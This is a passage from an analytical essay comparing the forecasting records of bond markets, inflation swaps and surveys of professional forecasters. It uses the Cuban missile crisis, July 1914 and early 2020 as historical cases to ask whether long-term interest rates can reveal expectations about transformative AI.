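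Despite these faults, federal funds futures had beaten statistical models and forecasts based on Treasury bills in earlier comparisons, though their errors were still large.

### What the experts predicted

Survey forecasts don't include the premium, because survey respondents aren't being paid to bear risk. That makes surveys a useful check on the bond market, but they turned out to have a large bias of their own.

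From the early 1980s to 2020, long-term US interest rates fell, with interruptions, from above 15% to below 1%. Gamber (2017), of the Congressional Budget Office, reports in *Did Treasury Debt Markets Anticipate the Persistent Decline in Long-Term Interest Rates?* that private forecasters consistently missed the decline, sometimes overestimating rates by a wide margin. The quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters did no better. In December 2014 Torsten Slok of Deutsche Bank plotted the survey's predictions of the ten-year yield over the previous decade against the outcomes. Business Insider's *Deutsche Bank's Top Economist Declares The 'Chart Of The Decade'* gives the average error at twelve months as 60 basis points. The survey was then predicting 3% for 2015, and Slok suggested subtracting the usual error to get 2.4%. The yield averaged about 2.1% in 2015, and it had been about 2.2%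 when Slok wrote, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly exact.

The bond market's implied forecast, read literally, was wrong in the same way as the forecasters' predictions. The yield curve sloped upward, which implies rising rates, but rates fell. A positive term premium explains some of the market's error but can't explain the forecasters'.

*The Survey-Based Term Premium in Comparison to the Realized Term Premium* shows how bias in economists' interest rate forecasts carries over into estimates of the term premium. One such estimate is the ten-year yield minus the average short rate that surveyed economists expect. Suppose the yield is 5% and economists expect short rates to average 4.5%, but they actually average 3%. The survey-based premium is half a percentage point, while the realised premium is two points, which is how much more the bond earned per year than repeated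 short-term lending. From the early 1990s, the survey-based premium trended downwards and stayed well below the realised premium, which had no trend after the mid-1980s. Statistical models that use surveys to estimate the premium can have the same bias.

Ten-year forecasts are also slow to score. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* for the Survey of Professional Forecasters include an annual question on the average ten-year yield over the current year and the next nine. At the end of 2026, the most recent answers anyone can check will be from early 2017.

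When rates finally rose, both groups' forecasts were too low instead of too high. At the end of 2021, futures prices implied a federal funds rate of a little under 1% at the end of 2022, and Fed officials' median projection was 0.9%. The rate ended 2022 between 4.25% and 4.5%, about three and a half points higher, which is too large a gap for any plausible premium to explain.

The following year allows a fairer comparison of markets and experts. Bankrate's *Survey* (2023) asked market analysts in March 2023 where the ten-year yield would be in a year. The yield was then 3.38%, and their average forecast was 3.7%. The one-year yield was about 4.3%, so the forward rate for the nine years starting in March 2024 was (10 × 3.38 − 4.3)/9, or about 3.3%. The actual ten-year yield in late March 2024 was about 4.2%. The analysts' forecast was therefore too low by about 0.5 percentage points, a no-change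 forecast by 0.8 and the forward rate by 0.9. This is weak evidence because it covers only one year, and the analysts' habit of predicting higher rates, which had made their forecasts much less accurate since the 1980s, happened to help.

### Inverted curves and recessions

The yield curve's reputation as a forecaster comes mostly from predicting recessions, although no bond's payout depends on whether one occurs. The curve is inverted when short-term yields are higher than long-term ones. Before the pandemic, AIER, an American research institute, described the curve's record since 1968 as perfect. Inversions had preceded all seven US recessions by roughly a year, and a recession had followed every inversion.

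There are two good reasons to expect the yield curve to flatten or invert before a recession. A central bank fighting inflation raises short rates, which slows the economy. Investors who see a slowdown coming expect the central bank to cut rates later, which holds long yields down.

Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin made the connection into a usable method in the 1990s. They fitted a probit model, a regression for outcomes that either happen or don't, to US data from 1960 to 1995:

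probability of recession in four quarters = Φ(a + b × spread).

The model puts the probability of a recession at Φ(a + b × spread), where the spread is the ten-year yield minus the three-month yield and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The estimates imply values of about −0.67 for a and −0.81 for b. With a spread of 1.2 percentage points, the model gives a 5% chance of recession. The chance is about 25% at a spread of zero, 50% at −0.8, and about 70% at −1.5. Because the model uses only the spread, it does not separate the term premium from expected short rates.

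Professional forecasters have good reason to use the yield spread, but for a long time they did not. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, compared a simple model based on the spread with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose panelists estimate the probability that the economy will shrink in each coming quarter. In real time, the model predicted recessions a few quarters ahead better than the forecasters did. Rudebusch and Williams called this a puzzle, because evidence on the spread had been public for two decades and the spread is free to look up. Economists predicting oil prices had made a similar error, doing worse than a futures price they could have copied.

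The result has held up. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, added the 2007 to 2009 recession, moved the start and end of the sample, and changed the measure of output, and the model still forecast better than the alternatives. *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists another successful replication, by Coe and Vahey in 2024, which found that measures of financial conditions also did well at the longer horizons.

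The yield curve inverted again in 2019, and a recession began in February 2020. The inversion counts as a correct prediction, although bond traders in 2019 were not forecasting the pandemic that caused the recession.

The next inversion was longer and deeper. The ten-year yield fell below the three-month yield in late October 2022 and stayed there until December 2024. By spring 2023 the New York Fed, which publishes a monthly probability from a model of this type, put the chance of a recession twelve months later at about 70%. Economists polled by The Wall Street Journal in October 2022 had similarly put the chance of a recession within a year at 63% on average.

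As of December 2026, no recession has followed the inversion, and the economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024. The committee that dates US recessions can take up to two years to announce one, but any recession that began within two years of the inversion would have been announced by now. A recession that starts in 2027 would come more than four years after the inversion, compared with the usual lag of about a year.

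A 70% forecast should fail three times in ten, so one miss does not refute the model. But the miss ends a record that people had described as perfect. That record was always short, with only eight independent successes, one for each recession since 1968.

Fama's older finding that the spread predicted changes in inflation well may explain why the inversion wrongly signaled a recession. In past cycles inflation usually came down through a recession, but after 2022 it fell by more than half without one. The inverted curve was a reasonable sign that investors expected lower inflation and lower short rates, and both arrived. The inversion was right about the direction of interest rates but early. In the spring of 2023 futures prices implied cuts within the year, but the Fed raised rates twice more and did not begin cutting until September 2024.

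### A signal that is not a forecast

Prices can be useful for prediction without being literal forecasts. Cochrane and Piazzesi found that the gap between the two-year forward rate and the one-year rate explained none of the variation in next year's rate. A regression on the one-year rate and four forward rates together explained 19%. Some of the regression's weights were negative, so a higher forward rate for one of the years went with a lower interest rate next year. No one could have derived these weights from investors' expectations. The same combination of rates also predicted the returns on longer bonds, with an R² of up to 44%, against about 18% for Fama and Bliss's method.

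Estrella and Mishkin's model works the same way. Its 25% chance of recession at a spread of zero comes entirely from what happened after earlier quarters with flat curves. The spread itself is not the market's estimate of that chance. Anyone with a record of past cases can calibrate a price like this, even if it does badly as a literal forecast, and then check the calibration on the next recession.

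Transformative AI has no past cases, so no regression can show how far yields usually move ten years before it arrives, or how often they move that way for other reasons. An analyst who wants an AI timeline from the yield curve has to use the literal reading, in which long yields reflect what investors expect, and that reading failed the long-yield test.

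## Inflation breakevens against surveys of forecasters

Inflation is a fairer test than interest rates of whether market prices can be read literally as forecasts. Some contracts pay out according to inflation, governments publish the outcome every month, and professional forecasters have answered surveys about it for decades. The best known of these contracts are TIPS, the US government's inflation-protected bonds. Economists who look for signs of AI in real interest rates also get those rates from TIPS, so the bonds' faults affect that work too.

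### From a breakeven to expected inflation

A breakeven differs from expected inflation because of the inflation risk premium and the liquidity premium, as Kim and colleagues showed, and because TIPS payments lag inflation. The government publishes the consumer price index (CPI) about two weeks after the month ends, so TIPS payments follow the index with a three-month delay, called the indexation lag. An investor who buys a five-year TIPS in January is compensated for inflation from the previous October until the October before the bond matures, and some of that inflation is already public when they buy.

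Suppose the five-year Treasury yields 4% and the five-year TIPS yields 1.6%. The breakeven is 2.4% a year, or about 12% over five years. If published data show that prices already rose 1% in the first month the bond covers, about 11% remains for the other four years and eleven months, or about 2.2% a year. The table adds the two premia, using invented but plausible sizes.

| Step | % a year |
|---|---|
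| Five-year Treasury yield | 4.0 |
| Minus five-year TIPS yield | −1.6 |
| Breakeven | 2.4 |
| Minus inflation already published | −0.2 |
| Minus inflation risk premium | −0.2 |
| Plus liquidity premium | +0.5 |
| Expected inflation | 2.5 |

The liquidity premium has a plus sign because it raises the TIPS yield, which narrows the breakeven.

In a crisis, the liquidity premium can outweigh everything else in the table. The ten-year breakeven fell from about 2.2% in early September 2008 to close to zero by late November, which as a forecast would mean almost no inflation for a decade. Over the same period, the median ten-year forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) stayed at 2.5%. Diercks, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *The Swaps Strike Back*, point to the fire sale of the large amount of TIPS that the investment bank Lehman Brothers had held as collateral before it failed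 in September.

D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2014) used a model of the whole set of bond yields to estimate the liquidity premium at up to 1 percentage point when TIPS were new and up to 3.5 points in the financial crisis. They later lowered the crisis peak to 3 points. A premium of about 2.5 points would reconcile a breakeven near zero with the survey's 2.5%. The premium in British inflation-linked bonds reached nearly 2.5 points at the same time. D'Amico and colleagues attribute this to a funding shortage that hit many markets at once.

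A similar swing happened in 2020, when the ten-year breakeven fell from about 1.6% in late February to 0.5% on 19 March and was back above 1% by mid-April. Some of the drop probably reflected lower inflation expectations, since the economy was shutting down and oil was getting cheaper. But if inflation averaged a full point less for ten years, prices would end up about 10% lower than they would otherwise have been, and it is hard to see why investors would come to expect that and then abandon half of that view within a month.

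### Inflation swaps

Most tests of market inflation forecasts use inflation swaps instead of TIPS. In a swap, the buyer agrees to pay a fixed rate and the seller agrees to pay whatever inflation turns out to be. On a one-year swap covering $1 million at a fixed rate of 2.5%, the buyer receives $15,000 if inflation is 4% and pays $5,000 if it is 2%. The fixed rate is the market-implied forecast, apart from any risk premium.

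A swap ties up much less cash than a bond because only the difference changes hands, and only at the end, so a shortage of cash distorts its price less. But trouble in the TIPS market can still spread to swaps, and each side risks the other not paying. Investors also trade fewer swaps, about $1 billion of inflation swaps a day in 2017 compared with nearly $20 billion of TIPS.

Swaps have the same three-month lag as TIPS, and it matters much more over one year than over five. Diercks and colleagues work through a swap agreed on 8 January 2023. It covers inflation from October 2022 to October 2023, and the November index was already out, so the contract contained one known month and eleven unknown ones. To isolate the unknown part, they calculate

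expected inflation = ((1 + swap rate) / (1 + known month's inflation))^(12/11) − 1.

If the swap rate is 3% and prices rose 1% in the known month, investors expect inflation at an annual rate of only about 2.2% over the other eleven months. Researchers who don't remove the known month compare the swap with the wrong period.

Bauer and McCarthy (2015), in *Can We Rely on Market-Based Inflation Forecasts?*, considered TIPS breakevens reliable only at longer maturities such as five and ten years. TIPS had not traded widely for long enough to test forecasts that far ahead. Inflation swaps come in every whole-year maturity from one to ten years, so what economists know about the accuracy of breakevens comes mostly from the short ones.

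### The case for surveys

Before swaps existed, researchers could only test whether ordinary Treasury yields helped predict inflation. The largest comparison, *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2007), scored forecasts of CPI inflation one year ahead, made from the end of 1985 to 2002. The no-change forecast in the table uses inflation over the past year.

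| Forecast | RMSE (percentage points) | Ratio to no-change |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| SPF, professional forecasters | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Livingston survey, economists | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Michigan survey, households | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Best model using economic activity | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| Best model using the yield curve | 1.24 | 1.05 |

Even households' forecasts were more accurate than those of the best of 15 yield-curve models. Some of those models allowed for risk premia that change over time, but this did not help. Ang and colleagues also tried correcting the surveys for past bias, which raised the SPF's RMSE from 0.88 to about 1.10. Correcting for past bias had also made forecasts from oil futures less accurate.

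Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, ran another large comparison and also found that surveys beat models, often by a wide margin. A simple rule did about as well as the survey forecasts. It starts from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves gradually towards the survey's long-run forecast. Apparently the forecasters' main advantages were knowing where inflation stood and where it would probably settle.

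Bauer and McCarthy then tested swaps directly, on forecasts made each quarter from July 2005 to July 2013. One year ahead, surveys were the most accurate. A constant forecast of 2.3%, the Federal Reserve's 2% target translated into CPI terms, was a close second. Swaps and the no-change forecast were the worst. Two years ahead, the gaps narrowed. Swaps did about as well as the SPF, and both did somewhat worse than the constant and no-change forecasts. All the RMSEs were between 1 and 2 percentage points.

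Bauer and McCarthy ignored the indexation lag in the first version of their article. In the corrected version, they reach a milder conclusion, that market forecasts are generally no more accurate than surveys or simple rules. They attribute the swaps' errors to extrapolation. When an oil shock moved current inflation, swap rates moved with it, as though the shock would last. Faust and Wright had also noticed short-term swap rates moving "almost in lockstep with past inflation".

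European evidence was more favorable to market-based forecasts. Meyler and Grothe, in *Inflation forecasts*, found that both swaps and surveys predicted euro area and US inflation one and two years ahead better than statistical benchmarks did. They could not compare swaps with surveys directly because of the indexation lag. *Inflation Expectations and Their Role in Eurosystem Forecasting*, a later ECB review by Baumann, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, also found that both beat the benchmarks, and that neither systematically beat the other.

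### Where swaps win

Diercks and colleagues, most of whom work at the Federal Reserve, reopened the question with monthly data from September 2004 to October 2022. They compared one-year swaps with Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly survey of 40 to 50 forecasters, after adjusting the survey's answers to cover the same eleven months as the swap. Their mean squared errors give these RMSEs, in percentage points:

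| Months compared | Swaps | Blue Chip | Months in which swaps were closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.01 | 1.98 | 56% |
| Without months when swaps implied deflation | 1.92 | 2.00 | 57.5% |
| Since 2011, without those months | 1.95 | 2.08 | 60% |
| Inflation above its median of about 2% | 2.16 | 2.39 | 68% |

Over the whole period the survey was slightly more accurate by RMSE, although swaps were closer to the outcome in most months, because swaps made a few very large errors. One-year swap rates were negative from October 2008 to May 2009, in January 2015, and from March to May 2020. Without these 12 of the 218 months, swaps were more accurate. None of the average differences is large enough to rule out chance. Swaps did significantly better only when Diercks and colleagues left out the 12 months and allowed the gap to vary with the state of the economy.

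Swaps were closer more often, probably because the survey forecasts varied so little. Their standard deviation was about 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 for swaps and 2.1 for actual inflation. The result is still surprising, because people surveyed tend to give the most likely outcome, while a swap rate should reflect the average of all outcomes. If inflation has a 90% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 8%, a forecaster will probably answer 2%, and the swap rate will be near 2.6%. The forecaster will usually be closer but will occasionally miss by a lot. This difference therefore can't explain why swaps were closer more often.

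The result differs from Bauer and McCarthy's for several reasons:

- Their period ended in 2013, before the inflation of 2021 and 2022, when swap rates rose sooner than survey forecasts.
- Three of their 33 forecast dates, or 9%, fell in months when swap rates were negative, against 5.5% in the longer sample.
- Quarterly surveys gave earlier studies only a fifth to a seventh as many observations.
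- Their survey forecasts did not cover quite the same months as the swaps.

A rule of ignoring swaps that implied deflation would leave out the market's worst months. Traders could have followed it, because they could see a negative swap rate on the day, but only someone who had watched 2008 would have thought of it. Diercks and colleagues partly address this problem with a combined forecast that gives swaps less weight as the swap rate falls. They estimated the weights using only past data and scored the forecasts from September 2006. The combined forecast had an RMSE of 1.97, about 4% lower than the survey's 2.06. Swaps alone had an RMSE of 2.10, and a simple average of the survey and swaps had 2.03.

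Results for Europe are similar one year ahead. *Evaluating Forecast Performance of Market-based Measures of Inflation Expectations in Europe* (Acharya, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) used data from the second quarter of 2014 to the end of 2023. Swaps were more accurate than surveys and the no-change forecast in both the euro area and the United Kingdom. The advantage came from the pandemic years, since all the forecasts were similar before then. Even the best euro-area forecast had an RMSE of 2.5 points. Swaps and surveys did about equally well over five years in the euro area and two in the UK. There was too little data to test whether any of the differences were significant. The latest five-year forecasts were made at the end of 2018, before anyone could react to the pandemic.

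In the newest test, *Regime-dependent predictive accuracy and structural stability of Eurozone inflation swaps* (Kothe, 2026) compares how accurately swaps forecast inflation in calm and volatile periods between 2008 and 2024. The root-mean-square error of one-year swaps was 0.79 percentage points in months when inflation was calm and 3.00 in months when it was volatile, with no significant bias in either.

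Three-year swaps did much worse. An unbiased forecast would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 when actual inflation is regressed on the swap rate. Kothe found a slope far from 1 in both calm and volatile months, and an intercept of 3.78 points in volatile ones. Kothe calls this a bias of 378 basis points, but the average error must have been smaller, because it can't exceed the RMSE, which was 2.92 points in those months. The intercept is so high because the slope is so low, so a higher swap rate was a poor sign of higher inflation. Much of this must come from one event, since three-year contracts from 2019 to early 2022 all covered the same surge in prices.

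### The surge of 2021 and 2022

Neither investors nor professional forecasters predicted the surge in inflation after 2020. At the end of that year the five-year breakeven was about 2%, but US consumer prices rose by about 4.5% a year over the next five years. That gap of 2.5 points is far larger than any estimate of the premia in a calm market. One-year swaps also underpredicted the surge, though by somewhat less than the Blue Chip survey did.

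In *From peak back to target*, Böninghausen, Gosselin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed monthly forecasts of euro-area inflation from two surveys of professional forecasters. Inflation had risen from 2% to 5% between July 2021 and January 2022, but the forecasters still expected only 1.6% over the next twelve months. Actual inflation was 8.6%. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they raised their forecast to 2.8%, and by September it was 4.3%, which proved exactly right. Soon after inflation peaked in October, they correctly predicted that it would return to about 2% between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

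Investors seem to have been too optimistic about how fast inflation would fall. Böninghausen and colleagues found that market prices in October 2022, with the premia removed, pointed to a return to 2% during 2023. Inflation was 2.9% that December. In the United States, the one-year swap rate on 8 November 2022 was 2.9%, while Blue Chip forecasters expected 3.7%. Consumer prices then rose at an annual rate of about 3.6% over the eleven months in question, almost exactly as the survey had forecast. Diercks and colleagues had presented the gap between the swap rate and the survey as a case where swaps might deserve more weight. This is only one month's comparison, but their sample ends just before it.

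Households predicted inflation better than professionals as it rose and worse as it fell. In the New York Fed's monthly survey, the median household forecast for the next year was 4.8% in June 2021 and 6.8% in June 2022. Actual inflation over those 12-month periods was 9.1% and 3.0%, respectively. Poleg, who charts the same survey against the CPI, describes the household forecasts as useful for direction but typically off by a meaningful margin.

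Households also react strongly to energy shocks. After the war with Iran began, euro-area consumers' median forecast for inflation over the next twelve months rose from 2.5% in February 2026 to 4.0% in March, according to the Turkish Ministry of Trade's *Consumers' Inflation Expectations Over the Next 12 Months In the Euro Area* (2026). That forecast can't be checked against actual inflation until spring 2027.

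### What removing the premia gains

Removing risk premia hardly improves market forecasts of inflation at short horizons, which suggests that premia are not the main reason those forecasts miss. Acharya and colleagues subtracted two different estimates of the inflation risk premium from European swap rates, and each improved the one-year forecasts only slightly. The longer forecasts did not improve much either. The small gain at one year fits the model by D'Amico and colleagues, in which the US one-year inflation risk premium averages −0.01 points, leaving little to remove except in a crisis.

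The gains are probably larger for TIPS, because of their liquidity premium. *Pricing TIPS and Treasuries with Linear Regressions* (Abrahams, Adrian and colleagues, 2012) presents a model that includes a measure of liquidity. The model's estimate of expected inflation predicted actual inflation better than the raw breakeven did.

Removing premia also brings market forecasts closer to surveys. Böninghausen and colleagues found that euro-area swap rates without their premia were closer to survey forecasts than to the original swap rates. Their model of the premia used no survey data, so the agreement is evidence that the method recovers what investors believe. This agreement doesn't make the beliefs more accurate, since investors and forecasters both missed the inflation surge.

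At long horizons the premium is larger, and economists disagree much more about its size. Diercks and colleagues collected estimates of the average inflation risk premium. For ten-year bonds between 2003 and 2008, Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch estimated it at about −0.05 percentage points, while the model by D'Amico and colleagues gave 0.64. Studies of other periods found 0.15 points at ten years, 0.5 at five to ten years, and nearly 2 in a long sample that included surveys. With a ten-year breakeven of 2.3% and no liquidity premium, these estimates would imply expected inflation of between about 0.3% and 2.35%.

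Ten-year outcomes arrive too slowly to show which model is right, and the choice of model also affects estimates of real interest rates. In late 2008, ten-year TIPS yields rose as investors sold the bonds. Taken at face value, the yields implied that real interest rates were rising during the worst recession since the 1930s. D'Amico and colleagues would have attributed most of the rise to the liquidity premium.

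## Why long horizons and unprecedented events weaken market forecasts

The market forecasts with the best records look about a year ahead at things like oil prices and inflation, and traders who get these right collect their profit soon afterwards. The link between what people believe and what they will pay is weaker for transformative AI, because it is a single event that has no precedent and may be decades away, and because nobody will be left to collect on a correct forecast if it goes badly.

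### Waiting for the payoff

Suppose a contract pays $1 in nine years if some event has happened by then, and everyone agrees that the chance is 30%. Each dollar put in bonds at 4% interest would grow to $1.42 over the same period, so, ignoring any risk premium, a buyer should pay at most 0.30/1.42, or about 21 cents, for the contract. Anyone who read that price as a probability would get 21% instead of 30%.

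Adding back the interest would solve the problem if buyers alone set the price, but sellers tie up money too. Someone who sells the contract for 40 cents has to put up the other 60 cents to guarantee payment, and on an exchange that pays no interest on this collateral, the money earns nothing for nine years. The seller has a 70% chance of ending up with the whole dollar. To match the bond, the seller can put up at most 0.70/1.42, or 49 cents, so the price must be at least 51 cents. At any price between 21 and 51 cents, a trader who knows the true probability does better by buying the bond. The range grows quickly with the horizon:

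| Years until payment | Buying beats the bond below | Selling beats the bond above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 cents | 33 cents |
| 9 | 21 cents | 51 cents |
| 30 | 9 cents | 78 cents |

Betting on a distant event ties up a trader's money until the market resolves, which economists call capital lock-up. This leaves a range of mispricings too small to be worth correcting. An exchange can narrow that range by paying interest on collateral. A trader can also avoid the wait by selling early, but this only helps if other traders have changed their minds by then.

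Lock-up is a smaller problem for government bonds. A trader who expects AI to push up long-term interest rates can borrow thirty-year bonds, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. Meanwhile the trader earns the short-term rate on the proceeds but owes the lender the bonds' interest. If the long yield is one percentage point above the short rate, waiting nine years costs roughly 9% of the amount sold.

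### Being right too early

Waiting is more dangerous if the price moves the wrong way in the meantime. Arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, can be risky and require capital, although textbooks describe it as doing neither. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an example in which two identical futures contracts on German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. The trader makes 5,000 marks when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the Frankfurt exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the prices will eventually meet.

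Most professional arbitrageurs also invest other people's money. Their clients don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it, so they judge the results. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that has invested everything in one trade changes size as follows:

new size = old size × (1 − a × loss),

where a measures how strongly clients react. If a $100 million fund loses 20% and a is 1, it has $80 million left. If a is 2, clients withdraw another $20 million. They do so just when the price is furthest from its true value and the trade is most attractive. This can be a sensible response, because clients can't tell bad luck from bad judgement. Fund managers know it may happen, so they bet less to begin with and the wrong price lasts longer. Many traders who bet against internet shares in the late 1990s lost their clients in this way before the shares collapsed.

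The model makes arbitrage easier in one respect, since everyone learns the true value on a known date. A bet on AI has no such date. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest betting against a fund of long-term inflation-protected Treasuries, which would lose about 60% of its value if real yields rose by three points. By the same arithmetic, the trader would lose about 20% if yields fell by one point. An investor in one of the triple-leveraged funds they mention would lose more than half from the same fall. Yields can easily move that far for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2022 the thirty-year real yield rose by two points, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve.

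Traders with little money can get around these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small investors who spent heavily on finding overvalued companies, then published their evidence, which brought the share prices down and earned them a profit. This works when other investors can check the evidence, as they can with a false set of accounts. People who expect transformative AI soon have already published their arguments, but nobody can check those in the same way.

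### Collecting on a catastrophe

Nobody can spend a payoff after human extinction, as Andrews and Farboodi pointed out. This is the collection problem.

Someone who expects extinction can still gain by spending earlier. Chow and colleagues imagine a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow at zero interest. That person expects to repay only $5 on average for every $10 borrowed, and borrowing stays worthwhile until the interest rate reaches 100%. If enough people borrowed and spent, or just saved less, interest rates would rise to reflect the forecast, even though nobody could collect a payoff after extinction.

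A believer can also sell bonds now and buy them back once others agree. This trade fails if extinction comes without warning. Chow and colleagues accept this exception but point out that it assumes both an extremely sudden jump in AI capabilities and traders who are bad at anticipating one.

The main objection is that too little money acts on these beliefs. Banks lend against income and property, so even a convinced believer can't borrow very much. If believers controlled $10 billion, that would be 0.06% of the $17 trillion of privately held Treasuries that Chow and colleagues counted in early 2023. One commenter on their post thought that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". That is harder to believe now, but traders can know the argument without trading on it. Another commenter noted that Jane Street, a trading firm whose staff include people familiar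 with the AI debate, does not make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. A third described an investor who is proved right after ten years and has a fortune but only three years of normal life to spend it in. Few people would find that attractive, and fewer still would give up other investments for it.

The Cuban missile crisis is the closest thing to a real test. President Kennedy announced the discovery of Soviet missiles on the evening of 22 October 1962. The Dow Jones share index had already fallen 1.85% that day on rumours, and it fell a further 2% the next day. Taken literally, a drop of almost 4% implies about a 4% chance of shares becoming worthless. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

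The historian Ferguson argues in *Earning from History?* (2008) that investors saw no point in hedging against a nuclear war, since their portfolios would have been the least of their concerns. The economist Hélène Rey doubted this in a reply published with the paper, because most economic models predict that people who expect the world to end will run down their savings. Chow and colleagues cite papers that support Rey, though they consider the evidence weak. These papers found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, and that shares of companies based in likely target cities did worse during the crisis. The difference between cities also matters only to investors who expected to survive, so it is evidence about a limited war rather than extinction.

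### Events that are priced but do not happen

Mexico fixed the peso at 12.5 to the dollar from 1954 until August 1976. For years before that, forward contracts implied that the peso would fall, but it didn't. A test of those forecasts in 1975 would have found them biased. When the peg broke, the peso lost more than a third of its value. Economists use the term "peso problem" for cases where a price reflects the chance of a rare event that is missing from the data, which makes a reasonable forecast look persistently wrong.

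Suppose investors see a 5% chance each year of a 40% devaluation. They will demand about two points of extra interest to hold the currency. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a devaluation, and in that case the market's forecast will have been too pessimistic every year.

Researchers usually study rare events by collecting more cases. In another reply to Ferguson, the economist Barry Eichengreen cites Robert Barro's count of economic disasters in 35 countries over the twentieth century. Barro defined a disaster as a fall of at least 15% in output per person, and estimated the chance of one at 1.7% a year. At that rate, a researcher with fifty years of data from a single country would have a 42% chance of seeing none. This method doesn't work for transformative AI, which has no past cases to count. If investors added half a percentage point to long yields because of AI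 and nothing happened for a decade, the standard models would probably treat that increase as term premium.

### Bond prices before July 1914

War between Europe's great powers was rare but imaginable in 1914, and investors had a lot to lose from it. Ferguson collected weekly government bond yields for that summer. Archduke Franz Ferdinand was murdered on 28 June.

| Date | Britain | Germany | Austria | Russia |
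|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33% | 3.90% | 4.71% | 4.13% |
| 10 July | 3.30% | 3.92% | 4.65% | 4.13% |
| 17 July | 3.29% | 3.92% | 4.94% | 4.13% |
| 24 July | 3.33% | 3.95% | 5.00% | 4.13% |
| 31 July | 3.55% | 4.11% | 5.13% | 4.24% |

Nearly three weeks after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, British bonds yielded slightly less than they had before it. Almost all of the rise in British yields came in the last week of July, when it cut bond prices by about 6%. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, the day before Germany declared war on Russia, and did not reopen until January.

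Prices moved earlier in places closer to the decisions. Austrian yields had jumped by 17 July. The Hamburg banker Max Warburg began selling immediately after the assassination, according to Ferguson's *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos* (2020). Standpoint's *Insider War Trading* (2014) reports that Dresdner Bank started dumping shares in Berlin on 18 July. Yet on 23 July Lord Rothschild, one of London's best-connected financiers, still wrote that he expected the dispute to end without fighting.

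Outside experts did no better. In the spring of 1914 Henry Noel Brailsford, who had just served on an international inquiry into the Balkan wars, wrote that there would be "no more wars among the six great powers". Norman Angell's bestseller *The Great Illusion* had argued that such a war made no economic sense. Even after the war began, investors misjudged its consequences. Russian bonds had fallen only 9% by mid-December 1914, about as much as British ones, but in 1918 the Bolsheviks stopped all payments on them.

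Historians disagree about how much investors had foreseen before that summer. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. But Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, conclude from falling bond prices that investors had begun to anticipate major wars because of the regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans. Both could be right, since investors may have seen a growing danger of war without knowing it would start in August 1914.

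In *Is bad news ever good for stocks?*, Verdickt used articles in *The Economist* to measure how much war news investors received each month between 1885 and 1913, and compared it with the returns on shares listed in Brussels. Shares fell by about 3% when threats of war rose and by about 9% when war broke out. After a threat, though, prices usually recovered within the year, so buying shares during a war scare was profitable for almost thirty years. This looks like a peso problem, because the profits were partly payment for bearing the risk of a war that does not appear in the data, which stop in December 1913.

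Investors were much more alert before the Second World War. Ferguson shows that German bonds began falling in London almost as soon as Hitler took office in January 1933, and that money was leaving London more than a year and a half before war broke out in 1939. The First World War had helped investors anticipate another war but misled them about what to own. American shares had been the best refuge in the first war, so many bought them again. From September 1939 to May 1945, British shares rose by 63% and American shares by only 6% in sterling terms. Anyone trying to profit from a correct AI timeline faces a harder problem, because no earlier case shows which assets would gain.

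### Share prices in early 2020

China confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the new coronavirus was spreading between people. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 3% between 17 and 31 January, then rose 5% to a record on 19 February. It was down 13% from that peak by 28 February and 34% by 23 March.

Some people outside finance were worried earlier. A journalist who had published an article about the virus in Vox on 6 February recalled, in a comment on Chow and colleagues' post, that their household was discussing what to stock up on that same day. Others had bought options that would pay if shares fell, and made large profits. But at the start of February, even most of the people who worried early thought containment would probably succeed. In a mid-January forecasting tournament, only one participant thought the virus was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

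Another commenter defended investors, arguing that they were waiting for evidence of spread outside China. On that commenter's timeline, 21 February was the first day that at least three other countries reported ten or more new cases, and shares had started falling the day before.

The timing is still evidence against the market. Suppose that on 6 February an investor saw a one in three chance that containment would fail, and thought failure would cut share prices by a third. Share prices should then have been about 11% lower than without the virus, but they were close to a record. The right discount may have been smaller, because the March low was an overreaction and the index regained its old peak in August. People are also more likely to remember their warnings when they prove correct. Even so, the market was probably two or three weeks behind the best-informed amateurs.

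That delay probably happened because investors were wrong about the virus. The usual obstacles don't explain it, since options were easy to buy, a bet against shares would have paid off within weeks, and the winner could have spent the money. Ferguson compares these investors to those of 1914, who mistook the July crisis for another Balkan dispute. In January 2020 the virus looked like another Asian coronavirus, and the earlier ones had not stopped the world economy.

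### What markets do well

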